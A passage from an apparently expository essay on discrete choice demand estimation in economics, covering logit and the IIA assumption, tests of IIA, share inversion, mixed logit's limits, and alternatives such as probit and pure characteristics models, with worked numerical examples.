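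But Berry and Pakes had shares from both before and after the new products arrived. In a counterfactual, the analyst has no shares for the new menu and must hold the average utilities fixed. Suppose she fits the model to the ten cars, then predicts the effect of adding 90 more that are nearly identical to them. With V still at −4.50, the share of households that buy no car falls from 90 to 47 percent, and the surplus rises from $1,054 to $7,470. If the new cars in fact attract hardly any new buyers, refitting the model would lower V to −6.80 for every car, including the original ten, which haven't changed. Bajari and Benkard argue that average utilities that have to change whenever products enter can't be stable descriptions of people's preferences.

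The same difficulty arises when an analyst removes products from the model to estimate their value. Removing 90 of the hundred cars at V = −6.80 reduces the surplus from $1,054 to $110. The model attributes about 90 percent of the benefit of having cars to those 90, even though households could still buy the remaining ten, which are nearly identical.

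## What the data settle and what the assumptions supply

Critics have pointed out problems with Luce-type models since 1960, and most users know about these problems. As Seshadri and Ugander explain in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020), analysts usually choose logit because it is easy to work with, not because they have considered IIA and accepted it. But without the model's assumptions, an analyst often cannot answer her question from the data she has.

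### What the assumptions make possible

Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more. Under IIA, an analyst can predict the shares on all of them from data on nine pairs. She picks one option as a reference and observes how often people choose each of the others over it, which gives her every option's weight relative to the reference. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm proved that she can recover the weights from any collection of menus if all the shares are positive and a chain of overlapping menus links every option to every other. If she has data only for {a, b} and {c, d}, she can compare a with b and c with d, but not a with c.

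Assuming independent taste shocks also keeps the number of parameters small. A hundred products form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own correlation between taste shocks, and independence sets all these correlations to zero.

With positive shares, an analyst can also work backwards from a product's share to its average utility. The economist Steven Berry introduced this method, known as share inversion, in 1994. For a plain logit it takes three steps:

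1. The outside option has V = 0, so its share is s(0) = 1/D, where D is the sum of all the weights. The share of product j is s(j) = exp(V(j))/D.
2. Dividing the second share by the first leaves exp(V(j)).
3. Taking logarithms gives V(j) = ln s(j) − ln s(0).

In the earlier bike example, 50.6 percent of people bought the city bike and 18.6 percent bought no bike. The difference between the natural logarithms of these two shares is 1, which is the city bike's V.

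The analyst can then write

ln s(j) − ln s(0) = β·x(j) − α·p(j) + ξ(j)

where ξ(j) is the quality that buyers see but the data do not record. Unlike a taste shock, it is the same for everyone. This is an ordinary linear equation, so she can use standard methods to deal with the fact that better products tend to cost more.

Suppose the true α is 0.1 per thousand dollars, and this year's version of a car costs $2,000 more but has unrecorded improvements worth 0.15. The left side of the equation falls by only 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, so an analyst who compares the two years would estimate α at 0.025, a quarter of its true value. Now suppose that higher shipping costs add $2,000 to the price in some regions, while the car stays the same. The left side falls by 0.2 in those regions, which gives the correct α. Shipping cost is an instrument, a variable that changes the price but is unrelated to unrecorded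 quality.

Mixed logit has no such formula for V, but a computer can find the average utilities by repeated correction. *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) describes the procedure. For a given spread of tastes, the computer guesses the average utilities, calculates the shares they imply, and adds ln(observed share) − ln(calculated share) to each guess. Repeating this leads to the same answer whatever the first guess. The instruments then help determine the spread of tastes as well as α.

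### Two towns with the same shares

Share inversion fits any set of positive shares exactly, so a good fit to one menu is not evidence for the model. Suppose that in both Northtown and Southtown, half the travelers drive and half take the red bus. The table shows how travelers in each town would rank the car, the red bus and a blue bus that does not run yet.

| Ranking, best to worst | Northtown | Southtown |
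|---|---|---|
| Car, red bus, blue bus | 25% | 16.7% |
| Car, blue bus, red bus | 25% | 16.7% |
| Red bus, blue bus, car | 25% | 16.7% |
| Blue bus, red bus, car | 25% | 16.7% |
| Red bus, car, blue bus | 0% | 16.7% |
| Blue bus, car, red bus | 0% | 16.7% |

When the blue bus starts running, the car keeps its 50 percent share in Northtown, because everyone who prefers the car to one bus also prefers it to the other. In Southtown the car's share falls to 33.3 percent. A third of Southtown's people rank the car between the two buses, and half of them had been driving only because the blue bus, their first choice, was not yet running.

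The two towns differ only in how travelers choose when the car and both buses are available. In each town, travelers split evenly between the car and the blue bus, and between the two buses, so observing every pair of options would not tell the towns apart. Counting more travelers before the blue bus arrives would not help either.

Logit with equal weights gives Southtown's answer, and a nested logit with λ close to zero gives Northtown's. We prefer Northtown's because we know the buses differ only in color, and hardly anyone would rank a car between them. Southtown's rankings might be more realistic if the new option were a train, but it is a mistake to assume them for every new product.

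### Which assumption causes which failure

The table matches the main assumptions with the failures they cause.

| Assumption | Failure | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Taste shocks are independent | A near copy takes buyers from unlike products, and lost buyers go to rivals in proportion to their shares | Plain logit; nested logit within each group; mixed logit for each person |
| Shocks have no upper limit | Demand never reaches zero, however high the price | Logit, nested logit, mixed logit and models with normal shocks |
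| Every product brings a new shock | Shares jump when two products become identical, and consumer gains grow without limit as copies are added | Plain and mixed logit; nested logit to a lesser degree; models with independent normal shocks |
| Shocks have the extreme-value distribution's upper tail | Markups stay above a fixed minimum, however many firms compete | Logit, nested logit and mixed logit |
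| Random coefficients are independent | Own-price elasticities depend almost entirely on price when purchase probabilities are small | Mixed logit with independent tastes |

Relaxing one assumption leaves the other failures in place. For example, letting price sensitivity be correlated with other tastes does not fix the problem of near-duplicate options, and a model with correlated normal shocks still predicts that some people would take the bus at a fare of a million dollars.

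### Testing IIA

The most direct test of IIA is to change the menu and see whether the ratios between shares change. In his 1959 book, Luce considered comparing the ratio of two options' shares when only those two are available with the ratio after a third is added. He calculated that a reliable answer would take thousands of observations.

A much smaller sample is enough to detect a large violation of IIA. With a random sample of 200 travelers, the standard error of the car's share would be about 3.5 percentage points, so Northtown's 50 percent would be easy to distinguish from the 33.3 percent that IIA predicts. In real cities, however, bus companies tend to add services where demand for buses is growing, so the car's share might fall for reasons unrelated to IIA.

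Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give a condition that covers any collection of menus. It concerns cycles of options in which each neighboring pair appears together on some menu. The Luce rule holds exactly when, for every such cycle, the product of the options' shares taken in one direction around the cycle equals the product taken in the other direction. Under the rule, the two products are equal because they contain the same weights and the same sums.

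Suppose two thirds of people choose the car over a bicycle, two thirds choose the red bus over the bicycle, and two thirds choose the blue bus over the bicycle. These three menus contain no cycle that could contradict the rule, and weights of 2, 2, 2 and 1 fit them exactly. If the car then gets 50 percent and each bus 25 percent when those three are on offer, there is a cycle from the car to the red bus to the bicycle and back:

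- Car from the menu of three, red bus over bicycle, bicycle over car: 0.5 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.111
- Red bus from the menu of three, bicycle over red bus, car over bicycle: 0.25 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.056

The products differ by a factor of two, so no set of weights fits all four menus. With real data the products are never exactly equal, so the analyst needs a statistical test to decide whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

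Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that many experiments in economics and psychology compare every option with a single reference option, as the first three menus here do, so they cannot test the rule without extra menus that create cycles. Choices that pass the test on pairs can still violate the rule on larger menus. Northtown's travelers, for example, satisfy the cycle condition on all three pairs but violate IIA when all three options are available.

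Testing IIA on every possible menu quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Seshadri and Ugander proved that the number of observations any general test needs, in the worst case, grows at least as fast as the square root of d, where d is the total number of options on all the menus, counting repeats. Going from ten options to twenty multiplies this minimum by about 45 if the test covers every menu, but only doubles it if the test covers pairs. So many observations are needed because people could obey IIA on every menu but one, and the analyst doesn't know which one. She needs far fewer if she knows which menus are likely to violate IIA, such as those with near copies.

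### The Hausman and McFadden test

Most analysts have data from only one menu. For them, McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed what became the best-known test of IIA. The analyst estimates the model twice, first with everyone's choices and then without one of the options and the people who chose it. If IIA holds, both estimates should be about the same. For a single coefficient, the test statistic is

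T = (second estimate − first estimate)² / (variance of second estimate − variance of first estimate)

A large T is evidence against the model. With several coefficients, the formula uses matrices, and the average value of T should equal the number of coefficients if the model is correct.

In the 1981 working paper version, Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the coefficient on running costs nearly tripled, while the one on purchase costs hardly changed. The full-sample estimates implied that households discounted future savings on running costs by about 120 percent a year, and the estimates from the smaller sample implied about 40 percent. The test statistic T was 20.9 with six coefficients, well above the 1 percent critical value of 16.8.

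Hausman and McFadden warned that a rejection could also mean that the analyst had chosen the wrong variables. The test also misses some violations of IIA. In small samples the estimated difference between the variances can be negative, which makes the test statistic T negative too. Hausman and McFadden suggested another formula that avoids this, but in such cases it always gave a T too small to reject IIA.

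The test also works only if people differ in something the analyst observes, such as the cost of running a dryer. In the earlier example with commuters and families, dropping the city bike's buyers from the data leaves the ratio between the other two shares unchanged, so the test would detect no problem. Yet the ratio would fall by about half if shops stopped selling the city bike.

This test and its main rivals have performed poorly in simulations, though in Hausman and McFadden's own example, with a sample of 1,000, one version of the test rejected a correct model almost exactly as often as it should. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, simulated the three most commonly discussed tests. According to Seshadri and Ugander's summary, the tests often rejected data generated by a logit, even in extremely large samples, and often accepted data from other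 models. Researchers now commonly advise against using them.

Newer tests may do better. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, by Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana, describes one that resembles the usual check that a regression's errors have constant variance and doesn't require the analyst to drop an option. Another approach is to fit a nested logit and test whether λ is 1, but this can detect only the kinds of similarity that the chosen groups allow.

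*Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2017) extended the original test to mixed logit, where IIA still holds for each person. In this model, dropping an option changes the mix of people in the sample. For example, people who buy something usually like the products' characteristics more than people who buy nothing. Hahn and colleagues correct for this by dividing each remaining option's share in the model by the total share of the remaining options.

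### Identification without the logit formula

Economists say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of such data would determine it exactly. In 2014, Steven Berry and Philip Haile proved that market shares can identify demand without extreme-value shocks or a particular distribution of tastes. Chen (2025), in *Reinterpreting demand estimation*, sets out what their proof requires:

- For each product, one observed characteristic must enter demand only through its sum with unrecorded quality, x(j) + ξ(j).
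- The analyst must be able to invert the shares, so that only one set of these sums is consistent with the observed shares, prices and other characteristics. Berry and Haile justify this by assuming that the products are substitutes in a fairly weak sense.
- There must be enough instruments.

When these conditions hold, the analyst no longer has to choose between p and log p, or to assume that price sensitivity is normally distributed or that tastes are independent. With enough data, she could therefore avoid imposing the link between own-price elasticity and price.

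With market-level data, the analyst needs instruments for every price and every quantity, which means a hundred instruments in a market with fifty products. *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* (Berry and Haile, 2022) shows that instruments for prices alone can be enough when there are data on individual buyers. Buyers in the same city face the same prices and the same unrecorded quality, so differences between their choices can't come from either.

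Even then, estimating demand without any assumed formula takes enormous amounts of data, because each product's share can depend on the prices and characteristics of every other product. *Uniformly Consistent Semi-nonparametric Demand Estimation with Micro-Data* (2026) starts from Berry and Haile's result for individual buyers but still assumes a manageable form for the function that connects utilities to shares. Chen notes that most models economists estimate add further such assumptions.

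The proof also does not cover every counterfactual. In Chen's version, every market contains the same products. Data from many cities with a car and a red bus could therefore identify the car's share at any combination of fares and driving costs in the data, but not its share after a blue bus arrives, because Northtown and Southtown would still look the same. Predictions for prices far outside the observed range still depend on an assumed formula.

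### Counterfactual homogeneity

Chen showed that Berry and Haile's conditions also limit how much markets can differ, a restriction he calls counterfactual homogeneity. For any two sets of prices and characteristics, the same function must convert every market's shares under one set into its shares under the other. Two markets with the same products, prices and shares today must therefore respond identically to any change in prices or characteristics.

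Suppose a brand of coffee costs $3 and has a 20 percent share in two cities. In one city everyone's price sensitivity is 1 per dollar, and in the other it is 0.5. If the price falls to $2, a plain logit gives a share of 40.5 percent in the first city and 29.2 percent in the second. Counterfactual homogeneity rules out such a pair of cities, because their demand curves cross at $3 and then separate. An analyst who can't tell which city is which can't predict either city's new share exactly, even if the prices were set at random.

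A standard mixed logit allows any amount of variation in tastes among people within a market. It also lets products' unrecorded quality vary between markets. But it assumes that tastes have the same distribution in every market, apart from differences that the analyst observes, such as income.

It is a strong assumption that the same function applies to every market, but any model that predicts each market's response exactly has to make it. A formula that turns any market's observed shares into its shares under new prices is itself such a function. Data on different groups of buyers within each market don't remove the restriction. Chen found that Berry and Haile's result for such data requires the same function to apply to every group and further restricts how groups can differ.

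There is some evidence against homogeneity. Chen applied Qian's test to the American car data from the 1995 study and rejected the assumption that the spread of tastes for horsepower and mileage was the same in every market (p = 0.003).

Chen suggests reading the models' predictions as extrapolations from averages. Researchers can use instruments to estimate how shares respond to prices on average across many markets. The model then adds the assumption that each market responds in the same way, after a suitable transformation of its shares. A prediction for a particular city is only as reliable as the assumption that its people resemble those elsewhere.

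### The size of the market

All these results take the list of products and the size of the market as given, but analysts often have to guess both. Bugni and colleagues cite a survey of 29 articles in leading economics journals that used mixed logit with market shares. Of these, 24 relied on an ad hoc assumption about the size of the market or the outside option. Only five articles checked whether the assumption affected the results.

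In a plain logit, the analyst can estimate α without knowing the outside share, because it cancels when she compares two products. But she needs the outside share to calculate diversion ratios. In the earlier example of compact cars, A and B each had 40 percent of the cars sold and the luxury car had 20 percent. If the analyst knows only these figures, the diversion ratio from A to B could be anything from zero to 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or 67 percent.

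In a mixed logit, the price coefficient becomes uncertain too. Bugni and colleagues simulated 50,000 markets with two products, where the outside share was usually about 99 percent. They calculated which values were consistent with the data if the analyst knew only that the outside share was at least 80 percent, or knew the share to within 5 percentage points. The table shows the results for price sensitivity and for one product in one of the markets.

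| | True value | Outside share at least 80% | Outside share known within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price sensitivity | 1 | 0.8 to 2.9 | 0.8 to 2.85 |
| Own-price elasticity | −1.74 | −2.88 to −0.83 | −2.53 to −1.38 |
| Markup | 1.01 | 0.61 to 2.12 | 0.69 to 1.27 |
| Diversion to the other product | 0.4% | 0 to 27% | 0.1 to 10% |

Approximations in the calculation make the ranges slightly too wide, but the ranges don't result from a shortage of data. Even when the analyst knew the outside share to within 5 points, the largest possible diversion ratio was more than twenty times the true one. An analyst who assumes an outside share gets a single number for each row, with a standard error that doesn't reflect the uncertainty about that share.

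### What the outside option contains

The contents of the outside option may also vary across markets. Liao and colleagues give the example of an expensive cereal sold mainly in rich neighborhoods, where people who skip cereal may have smoked salmon or quiche for breakfast. The outside option could then have a larger share in markets that sell the expensive cereal than in markets that don't. A standard random utility model rules this out, but it can happen even if every buyer maximizes her utility, because the outside option is better in the rich neighborhoods.

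An analyst may also leave out products that buyers consider close alternatives. In *The Choice Set Matters*, Campbell (2026) removed luxury brands from the 1995 study's car data and counted their buyers as choosing the outside option. To isolate this error, he also created artificial shares that each model fitted perfectly when all the cars were included.

With the artificial shares, removing the luxury cars hardly changed the elasticities in a plain logit. Under IIA, the missing cars change ln s(j) − ln s(0) by the same amount for every remaining car in a given year, so a separate constant for each year absorbs the error. In the mixed logit, the own-price elasticities of the remaining cars often changed by 20 to 30 percent, and the cross-price elasticities often by more. Luxury buyers tend to be less sensitive to price, so removing their choices removes much of the evidence about less price-sensitive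 people. In this respect, the mixed logit depends more than the plain logit on a correct list of products.

Plain logit has this advantage only when it is the correct model. With the real car data, its elasticities also changed when Campbell removed the luxury brands, and adding a constant for each year made the differences larger.

In a second simulation, Campbell used a cereal market where richer people were less sensitive to price, with a coefficient of +13.96 linking income to price sensitivity. He then added a specialty store that sold premium versions of every cereal, but only in high-income markets. With data from both kinds of store, the model recovered the true coefficient. When he left out the specialty store and counted its customers as buying nothing, the estimate was −2.36, which wrongly implies that richer people are more sensitive to price. This is probably because many rich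 customers had switched to the specialty store, so they seemed unwilling to pay for cereal in the remaining data.

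## Repairs and alternatives, and what each gives up

The best argument for keeping mixed logit is McFadden and Train's theorem that it can approximate nearly any random utility model as closely as one likes. On this view, if a mixed logit predicts badly, it is too simple, and the analyst should add characteristics or a richer distribution of tastes instead of switching models.

### Approximating other models with mixed logit

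McFadden and Train build the approximation in three steps:

1. Replace each person's true utility with a polynomial in the characteristics, which is a sum of terms such as weight, weight squared and weight times speed. With enough terms, a polynomial can come very close to any continuous utility.
2. Let the coefficients on these terms vary between people in the same way as the true utilities do.
3. Add an extreme-value shock to every product, but make it so small that it hardly ever changes anyone's choice.

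Logit fixes the size of the shock, so in practice the third step means multiplying all the coefficients by a large number c. Suppose someone's true utility is one unit higher for the car than for the bus, so she always drives. The mixed logit gives her a 73.1 percent chance of driving when c is 1, 99.3 percent when c is 5 and 99.995 percent when c is 10.

McFadden and Train's theorem explicitly excludes menus whose options become indistinguishable in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about near copies. If someone's utility is only 0.01 higher for one bus than for another, a mixed logit with c = 10 gives her a 52.5 percent chance of choosing the better bus, when she should always choose it.

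Lu and Saito also found, among other limits, that the analyst has to include the right powers of the characteristics. Suppose three ciders have a sweetness of 0, 0.5 and 1, and drinkers' favorite levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the drinkers are closest to the middle cider. If the analyst assumes that utility is a coefficient times sweetness, everyone in the model wants either the driest or the sweetest cider. The middle cider's predicted market share can then never exceed a third, whatever the distribution of the coefficient.

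Adding sweetness squared solves this problem, because minus the squared distance from a person's favorite level is a polynomial of degree two. If people's true utilities have degree three, a mixed logit of degree two cannot approximate their choices on every menu, except in special cases where a simpler polynomial ranks the products the same way. Lu and Saito note that most applied work uses degree one.

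The coefficients may also have to grow without limit. If the analyst restricts them to a fixed range, which makes estimation easier, the approximation generally fails. McFadden and Train recognized that estimates could grow this way but thought they rarely would. In practice, any model will miss some part of people's utility, and the shocks will account for what is missing. This keeps the coefficients finite, but it also leaves the shocks large enough to cause the usual problems with near copies.

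Finally, no mixed logit comes close to a pure characteristics model on all menus at once. Lu and Saito's proof also shows how large the error must be:

1. Compare a menu that contains products x and y with one that contains y and two near copies of x. In a pure characteristics model, y has almost the same share on both menus.
2. Now choose an x that is itself very similar to y. Any mixed logit gives y about half of the market on the first menu and about a third on the second.
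3. The true shares are almost equal and the predicted ones differ by a sixth. At least one prediction must therefore be wrong by about a twelfth or more, which is 8.3 percentage points.

A better mixed logit makes such errors only on menus with more similar products, but it never eliminates them.

### More products than characteristics

Many analysts work with a fixed list of products and want to know what happens when one of them is removed. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2023) show that a mixed logit can approximate the choices of any population of utility maximizers on every menu formed from such a list if and only if no product's characteristics equal a weighted sum of the other products' characteristics, with weights that add up to one. To check this condition, it is nearly always enough to confirm that the number of characteristics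 is at least the number of products minus one.

The three ciders fail this test because the middle one's sweetness is the average of the other two. Adding a second characteristic, such as alcohol content, would let them pass unless the middle cider were also exactly halfway between the others in alcohol. With a hundred products, the analyst would need 99 characteristics.

Giving each product its own constant in V, as analysts often do, does not solve the problem. Suppose half the drinkers rank the ciders middle, sweet, dry, and the other half have the reverse ranking. Ignoring the shocks, subtracting the second group's utilities from the first group's cancels the constants and leaves (b − b′) times sweetness, where b and b′ are the two groups' coefficients on sweetness. To produce both rankings, this difference would have to be highest for the middle cider and lowest for the dry one. A straight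 line can't be highest at a middle value, so a constant that helps the model fit one group makes it fit the other worse.

Chang and colleagues measured the resulting errors in data on four fishing sites, described by price and a measure of quality. A mixed logit with linear utility could not represent half of the 24 possible rankings of the sites. For some populations in which everyone had one of these rankings, even the closest mixed logit got choice probabilities wrong by more than 70 percentage points.

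A later version, *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026), uses four DVDs, described by their price per disc and the number of helpful votes on their reviews. Without product constants, the model can predict only limited switching between certain pairs of DVDs. If a shop stops selling DVD 1, the predicted share of DVD 3 can rise by at most 13.8 percentage points, and if it stops selling DVD 2, the predicted share of DVD 4 can rise by at most 11.1 points.

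Such limits could lead a shop to drop the wrong product. In the paper's example, option 4 is buying nothing, and DVD 3 is the most profitable. A quarter of customers want DVD 1 and would otherwise buy DVD 3. Another quarter want DVD 2 and would otherwise buy nothing. The shop should therefore drop DVD 1, but the model cannot predict that so many of DVD 1's buyers would switch to DVD 3, or that so many of DVD 2's buyers would buy nothing. The shop may drop DVD 2 instead and lose a quarter of its customers.

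A mixed logit with product constants can predict any amount of switching between a single pair of DVDs. But the constants must stay the same across all menus and groups of buyers, so the model cannot fit some populations that are split evenly between a ranking and its reverse.

Adding the squares and product of the two characteristics removed these errors, because it gave the model five characteristics instead of two. It also makes the model harder to estimate, since five normally distributed tastes that may be correlated have 20 parameters. Meeting the condition for a hundred products with two characteristics would generally require a polynomial of degree 13.

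The condition may also require more flexibility than is useful. A model must be able to represent people who rank the car between the red bus and the blue bus, though hardly anyone does. A model that rules out such rankings fails the condition but may predict better. The condition also applies to models with normal shocks and varying tastes, so switching to another shock distribution would not help.

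### Probit

Probit replaces the extreme-value shocks with normal ones that may be correlated, as in the model Hausman and Wise proposed in 1978. If the two buses' shocks are highly correlated, adding the second bus takes little share from the car. Similarly, if two compact cars have highly correlated shocks, most of the buyers who leave one switch to the other, whatever their market shares.

The analyst has to estimate or assume these correlations. Only differences in utility affect choices, and the scale of utility is arbitrary, so a probit with n options has n(n − 1)/2 − 1 free variances and correlations. That is 2 for three options, 44 for ten and 4,949 for a hundred. A new product adds more, and the added ones can't be estimated from past choices.

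One solution is to derive the correlations from the characteristics, by assuming that people's tastes for each characteristic are normally distributed. Two similar buses then have similar random utilities. But if each product also keeps an independent normal shock, the model is very close to a mixed logit with normal tastes, and adding a near copy still causes a jump in demand.

Probit used to be much slower to compute. McFadden and Train point out that an analyst can approximate a probit with a mixed logit that has the same distribution of tastes. They cite simulations by Brownstone and Train and by Ben-Akiva and Bolduc in which this approximation was as fast and accurate as the methods designed for probit. A probit with independent shocks therefore has few advantages over mixed logit, apart from a thinner tail. Under such a probit, demand still never reaches zero, and markups fall only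 slowly as firms enter.

### Estimating a pure characteristics model

Removing the independent shocks altogether solves more of the problems. In a pure characteristics model, near copies cause no jump in demand, demand for a product can fall to zero, and the gain from adding similar products has a limit, but the model is difficult to estimate.

To see why, suppose everyone agrees about the quality of bikes and people differ only in price sensitivity, which is spread evenly between 0 and 2 quality points per hundred dollars. A city bike scores 6 for quality and costs $500, and a cargo bike scores 11 and costs $1,500. Someone prefers the city bike to no bike if her price sensitivity is below 6/5 = 1.2, and the cargo bike to the city bike if it is below (11 − 6)/(15 − 5) = 0.5. The cargo bike therefore gets 25 percent of the market and the city bike 35 percent, and 40 percent of people buy nothing.

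Competition in this model is very local. If the cargo bike becomes slightly more expensive, only the 0.5 cutoff changes, so every buyer it loses switches to the city bike. A logit would predict that more of them buy no bike than switch.

The model may also predict that some products have no buyers. Suppose a third bike scores 8 for quality and costs $1,000. It beats the city bike only for people with a price sensitivity below 0.4, and the cargo bike only for people with one above 0.6, so the model predicts that nobody buys it. If some people do, the analyst has to conclude that something the data do not record raises its quality above 8.5.

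Berry and Pakes extend this calculation to several characteristics by simulating many people's tastes, finding the cutoffs for each person and averaging the results. The hard part is to work backwards from the observed shares to each product's unrecorded quality. Mixed logit has a reliable method for this, which quickly converges to the answer. For the pure characteristics model, they had to combine three methods:

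- They start with a mixed logit whose shocks are very small. They can't shrink the shocks indefinitely, because the exponentials in the formula become too large for the computer.
- They then adjust one product's quality at a time until its predicted share matches the observed one. This sometimes slows almost to a halt before reaching the answer.
- If it does, they solve an easier problem with a known answer and gradually change it into the real one.

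In an example with five products, the full procedure recovered the true qualities exactly. A mixed logit with shocks of the usual size took 2 percent as long, but its estimates were almost unrelated to the true values. With shocks a fiftieth as large, its errors were one or two percent, but it took 58 percent as long as the full procedure.

The pure characteristics model does have a computational advantage in needing fewer simulated people. Fifty were enough for a simple version with two hundred products, while a logit-type model with a hundred products needed more than two thousand.

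### Elasticities in simulated markets

Berry and Pakes also compared the methods' elasticities in the simulated computer market that they used to measure consumer gains. The table shows own-price elasticities for the five cheapest products. For the last column, they took the spread of tastes from the mixed logit estimates, removed the shocks, and recalculated the products' qualities to fit the shares.

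| Price | True elasticity | Pure characteristics | Mixed logit | Mixed logit tastes, shocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | −11.0 | −14.6 | −1.8 | −14.6 |
| 1.58 | −26.8 | −24.5 | −2.3 | −24.7 |
| 2.93 | −30.8 | −46.3 | −2.9 | −45.3 |
| 3.85 | −100.0 | −100.0 | −3.7 | −100.0 |
| 4.01 | −63.4 | −58.5 | −4.9 | −57.9 |

The fourth product has such close rivals that it would lose all its buyers if its price rose by one percent. Mixed logit predicts a loss of less than 4 percent of them.

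The last column points to an easy repair. The mixed logit estimated the spread of tastes quite well, and most of the error in its elasticities came from the shocks. Berry and Pakes propose estimating an ordinary mixed logit, then calculating its predictions with and without the shocks. If the predictions differ a lot, the answer depends on an assumption that the data may not support.

These results come from a single simulated dataset in which buyers had no independent shocks. They show how badly mixed logit can do when the pure characteristics model is correct, but not which model better describes real buyers.

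### Computers and Norwegian cars

Benkard and Bajari (2004), in *Demand Estimation with Heterogeneous Consumers and Unobserved Product Characteristics*, estimated a pure characteristics model for 695 desktop computers sold in the United States in December 1999. For 357 of them, another computer was cheaper and better on all 19 recorded characteristics, so nobody in the model would have bought them unless they had some unrecorded quality.

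Benkard and Bajari inferred each computer's unrecorded quality from its price. A computer that costs more than 80 percent of computers with the same recorded characteristics gets a score of 0.8. This works only if unrecorded quality is independent of the recorded characteristics. Each purchase then rules out some tastes. If someone bought one computer when another with more memory cost $100 more, the extra memory and other differences can't have been worth more than $100 to her. Benkard and Bajari did not have to assume that tastes follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution.

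The median own-price elasticity was about −100. A firm with one product maximizes profit when its markup, as a fraction of the price, equals one divided by the size of the elasticity, so this would imply markups of about 1 percent. Benkard and Bajari considered this implausible and blamed the assumption that every buyer knows all 695 computers. When they kept only the 24 best-selling computers, the median was −11.

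Thomassen (2010), in *Bounds on willingness-to-pay in a pure-characteristics model*, found the same problem in data on new cars sold in Norway in 2004. The data included 30 characteristics and 904 variants, which differed in features such as engine and body style. The table shows how both studies' results depend on the number of products the analyst includes.

| Market | Products included | Median own-price elasticity |
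|---|---|---|
| Computers | All 695 | −100 |
| Computers | 24 best sellers | −11 |
| Cars | All 904 variants | −35 |
| Cars | Best-selling variant of each of 197 models | −13 |
| Cars | 40 models with the largest shares | −5 |

Neither study has a firm rule for which products buyers consider. A pure characteristics model doesn't need an assumption about taste shocks, but its elasticities depend heavily on the list of products. With 197 car models on the list, Thomassen got an average markup of 11.4 percent, which he thought was probably too low. The 1995 study of American cars by Berry and colleagues found 23.9 percent.

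The model did better at identifying close rivals. Thomassen judged its choices of closest substitutes very realistic, and distant cars had cross-price elasticities of zero or nearly zero. But these results also depended on which cars he included. Only two of the Audi A4's ten closest substitutes were the same whether he included all variants or one per model, compared with six for the Volkswagen Golf.

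Thomassen doubted that limited information fully explains the high elasticities, because buyers can rule out most cars at a glance and study only a few. People may also have real tastes for particular products, and would keep buying one even if an almost identical rival became slightly cheaper. In that case the independent shock represents those tastes, and removing it makes demand too sensitive to price.

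### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, avoids much of the computation by calculating the range of values consistent with each person's choices. Suppose a household agrees to pay $60 to restore 10 miles of streams but refuses to pay $150 for 15 miles. If every mile is worth the same to the household, each is worth between $6 and $10, so 20 miles are worth between $120 and $200. With more characteristics, a computer searches for the highest and lowest values that fit all the household's choices. A more general version drops the assumption that every mile is worth the same.

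If no set of tastes fits all the choices, the method adds the smallest errors that make them consistent. Logit instead assumes a distribution for the shocks from the start.

Banzhaf applied the method to a survey about repairing acid rain damage in the Southern Appalachian Mountains. The average household's value for a set of improvements was between $44 and $210. A mixed logit gave $49, near the bottom of this range. The method's average error was about $0.75, compared with about $75 in the mixed logit, and 97 percent of the observations needed no error.

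This suggests that people's choices may be less random than logit implies, but the comparison favors the new method because it minimizes the errors. A flexible model can also fit a short series of answers from one household fairly easily. The wide range shows how much of the mixed logit's precision came from its assumptions.

The method needs several choices from each household, or from a group of people with the same tastes. It also assumes that unrecorded quality is unrelated to price and the other characteristics. This assumption is reasonable in a survey where the researcher sets the prices, but not in most markets, because better products tend to cost more.

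### Linear demand from individual choices

Linear demand reaches zero at a finite price, and it doesn't force buyers who leave one product to divide among the others in proportion to market shares. A simple market in which each person chooses a single product can produce linear demand.

Suppose there are three bakeries, and each customer considers only two of them, with a third of customers considering each pair. Among those who consider A and B, the extra value they place on A's bread is spread evenly between −$5 and $5. A fraction 1/2 + (p(B) − p(A))/10 of them therefore buy from A. The same holds for the other pairs. Adding up A's customers gives

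s(A) = 1/3 − p(A)/15 + p(B)/30 + p(C)/30

This is linear in all three prices, and each customer buys from the bakery she likes best at those prices. If A charges $5 more than both rivals, its share is zero. If more people compare A with B than A with C, a price rise at A sends more customers to B than to C, regardless of the rivals' shares.

The formula holds only while the price differences stay within $5. Beyond that it can give negative shares, though actual demand can't fall below zero. The analyst also has to know how many customers consider each pair of products, and a hundred products form thousands of pairs. When a fourth bakery opens, the formula doesn't determine who will consider it, even if it is an exact copy of A. Linear demand therefore needs further assumptions to predict the effect of a new bakery, while logit predicts it without them, but poorly.

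### Flexible demand without individual utilities

The estimator in Monardo's *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets* (2026) goes further and drops the assumptions about individual utility. In his simulations, it did better than a mixed logit that assumed the wrong distribution of tastes, but not better than one that assumed the right distribution.

The estimator is most useful for questions about moderate price changes in markets with plenty of data. Many flexible curves fit the data equally well but give different predictions far outside the observed range of prices. A theory of individual choice helps narrow down the curves, but the theory can be wrong.

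### The weighted linear model

Chambers, Masatlioglu, Natenzon and Raymond proposed a different kind of alternative in 2025, which keeps a simple formula for the shares. In their weighted linear model, each option x has a value u(x) and a positive salience w(x), and its share on menu A is

P(x, A) = u(x) + w(x) × (1 − U(A)) / W(A)

where U(A) and W(A) are the sums of the values and saliences on the menu. Each option starts with a share equal to its value. If the values add up to less than one, the options divide the remainder in proportion to their salience. If they add up to more than one, the options give up the excess in the same proportion.

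We can apply this to the buses by giving each bus a value of 0 and a salience of 1, and the car a value of 0.375 and a salience of 0.25.

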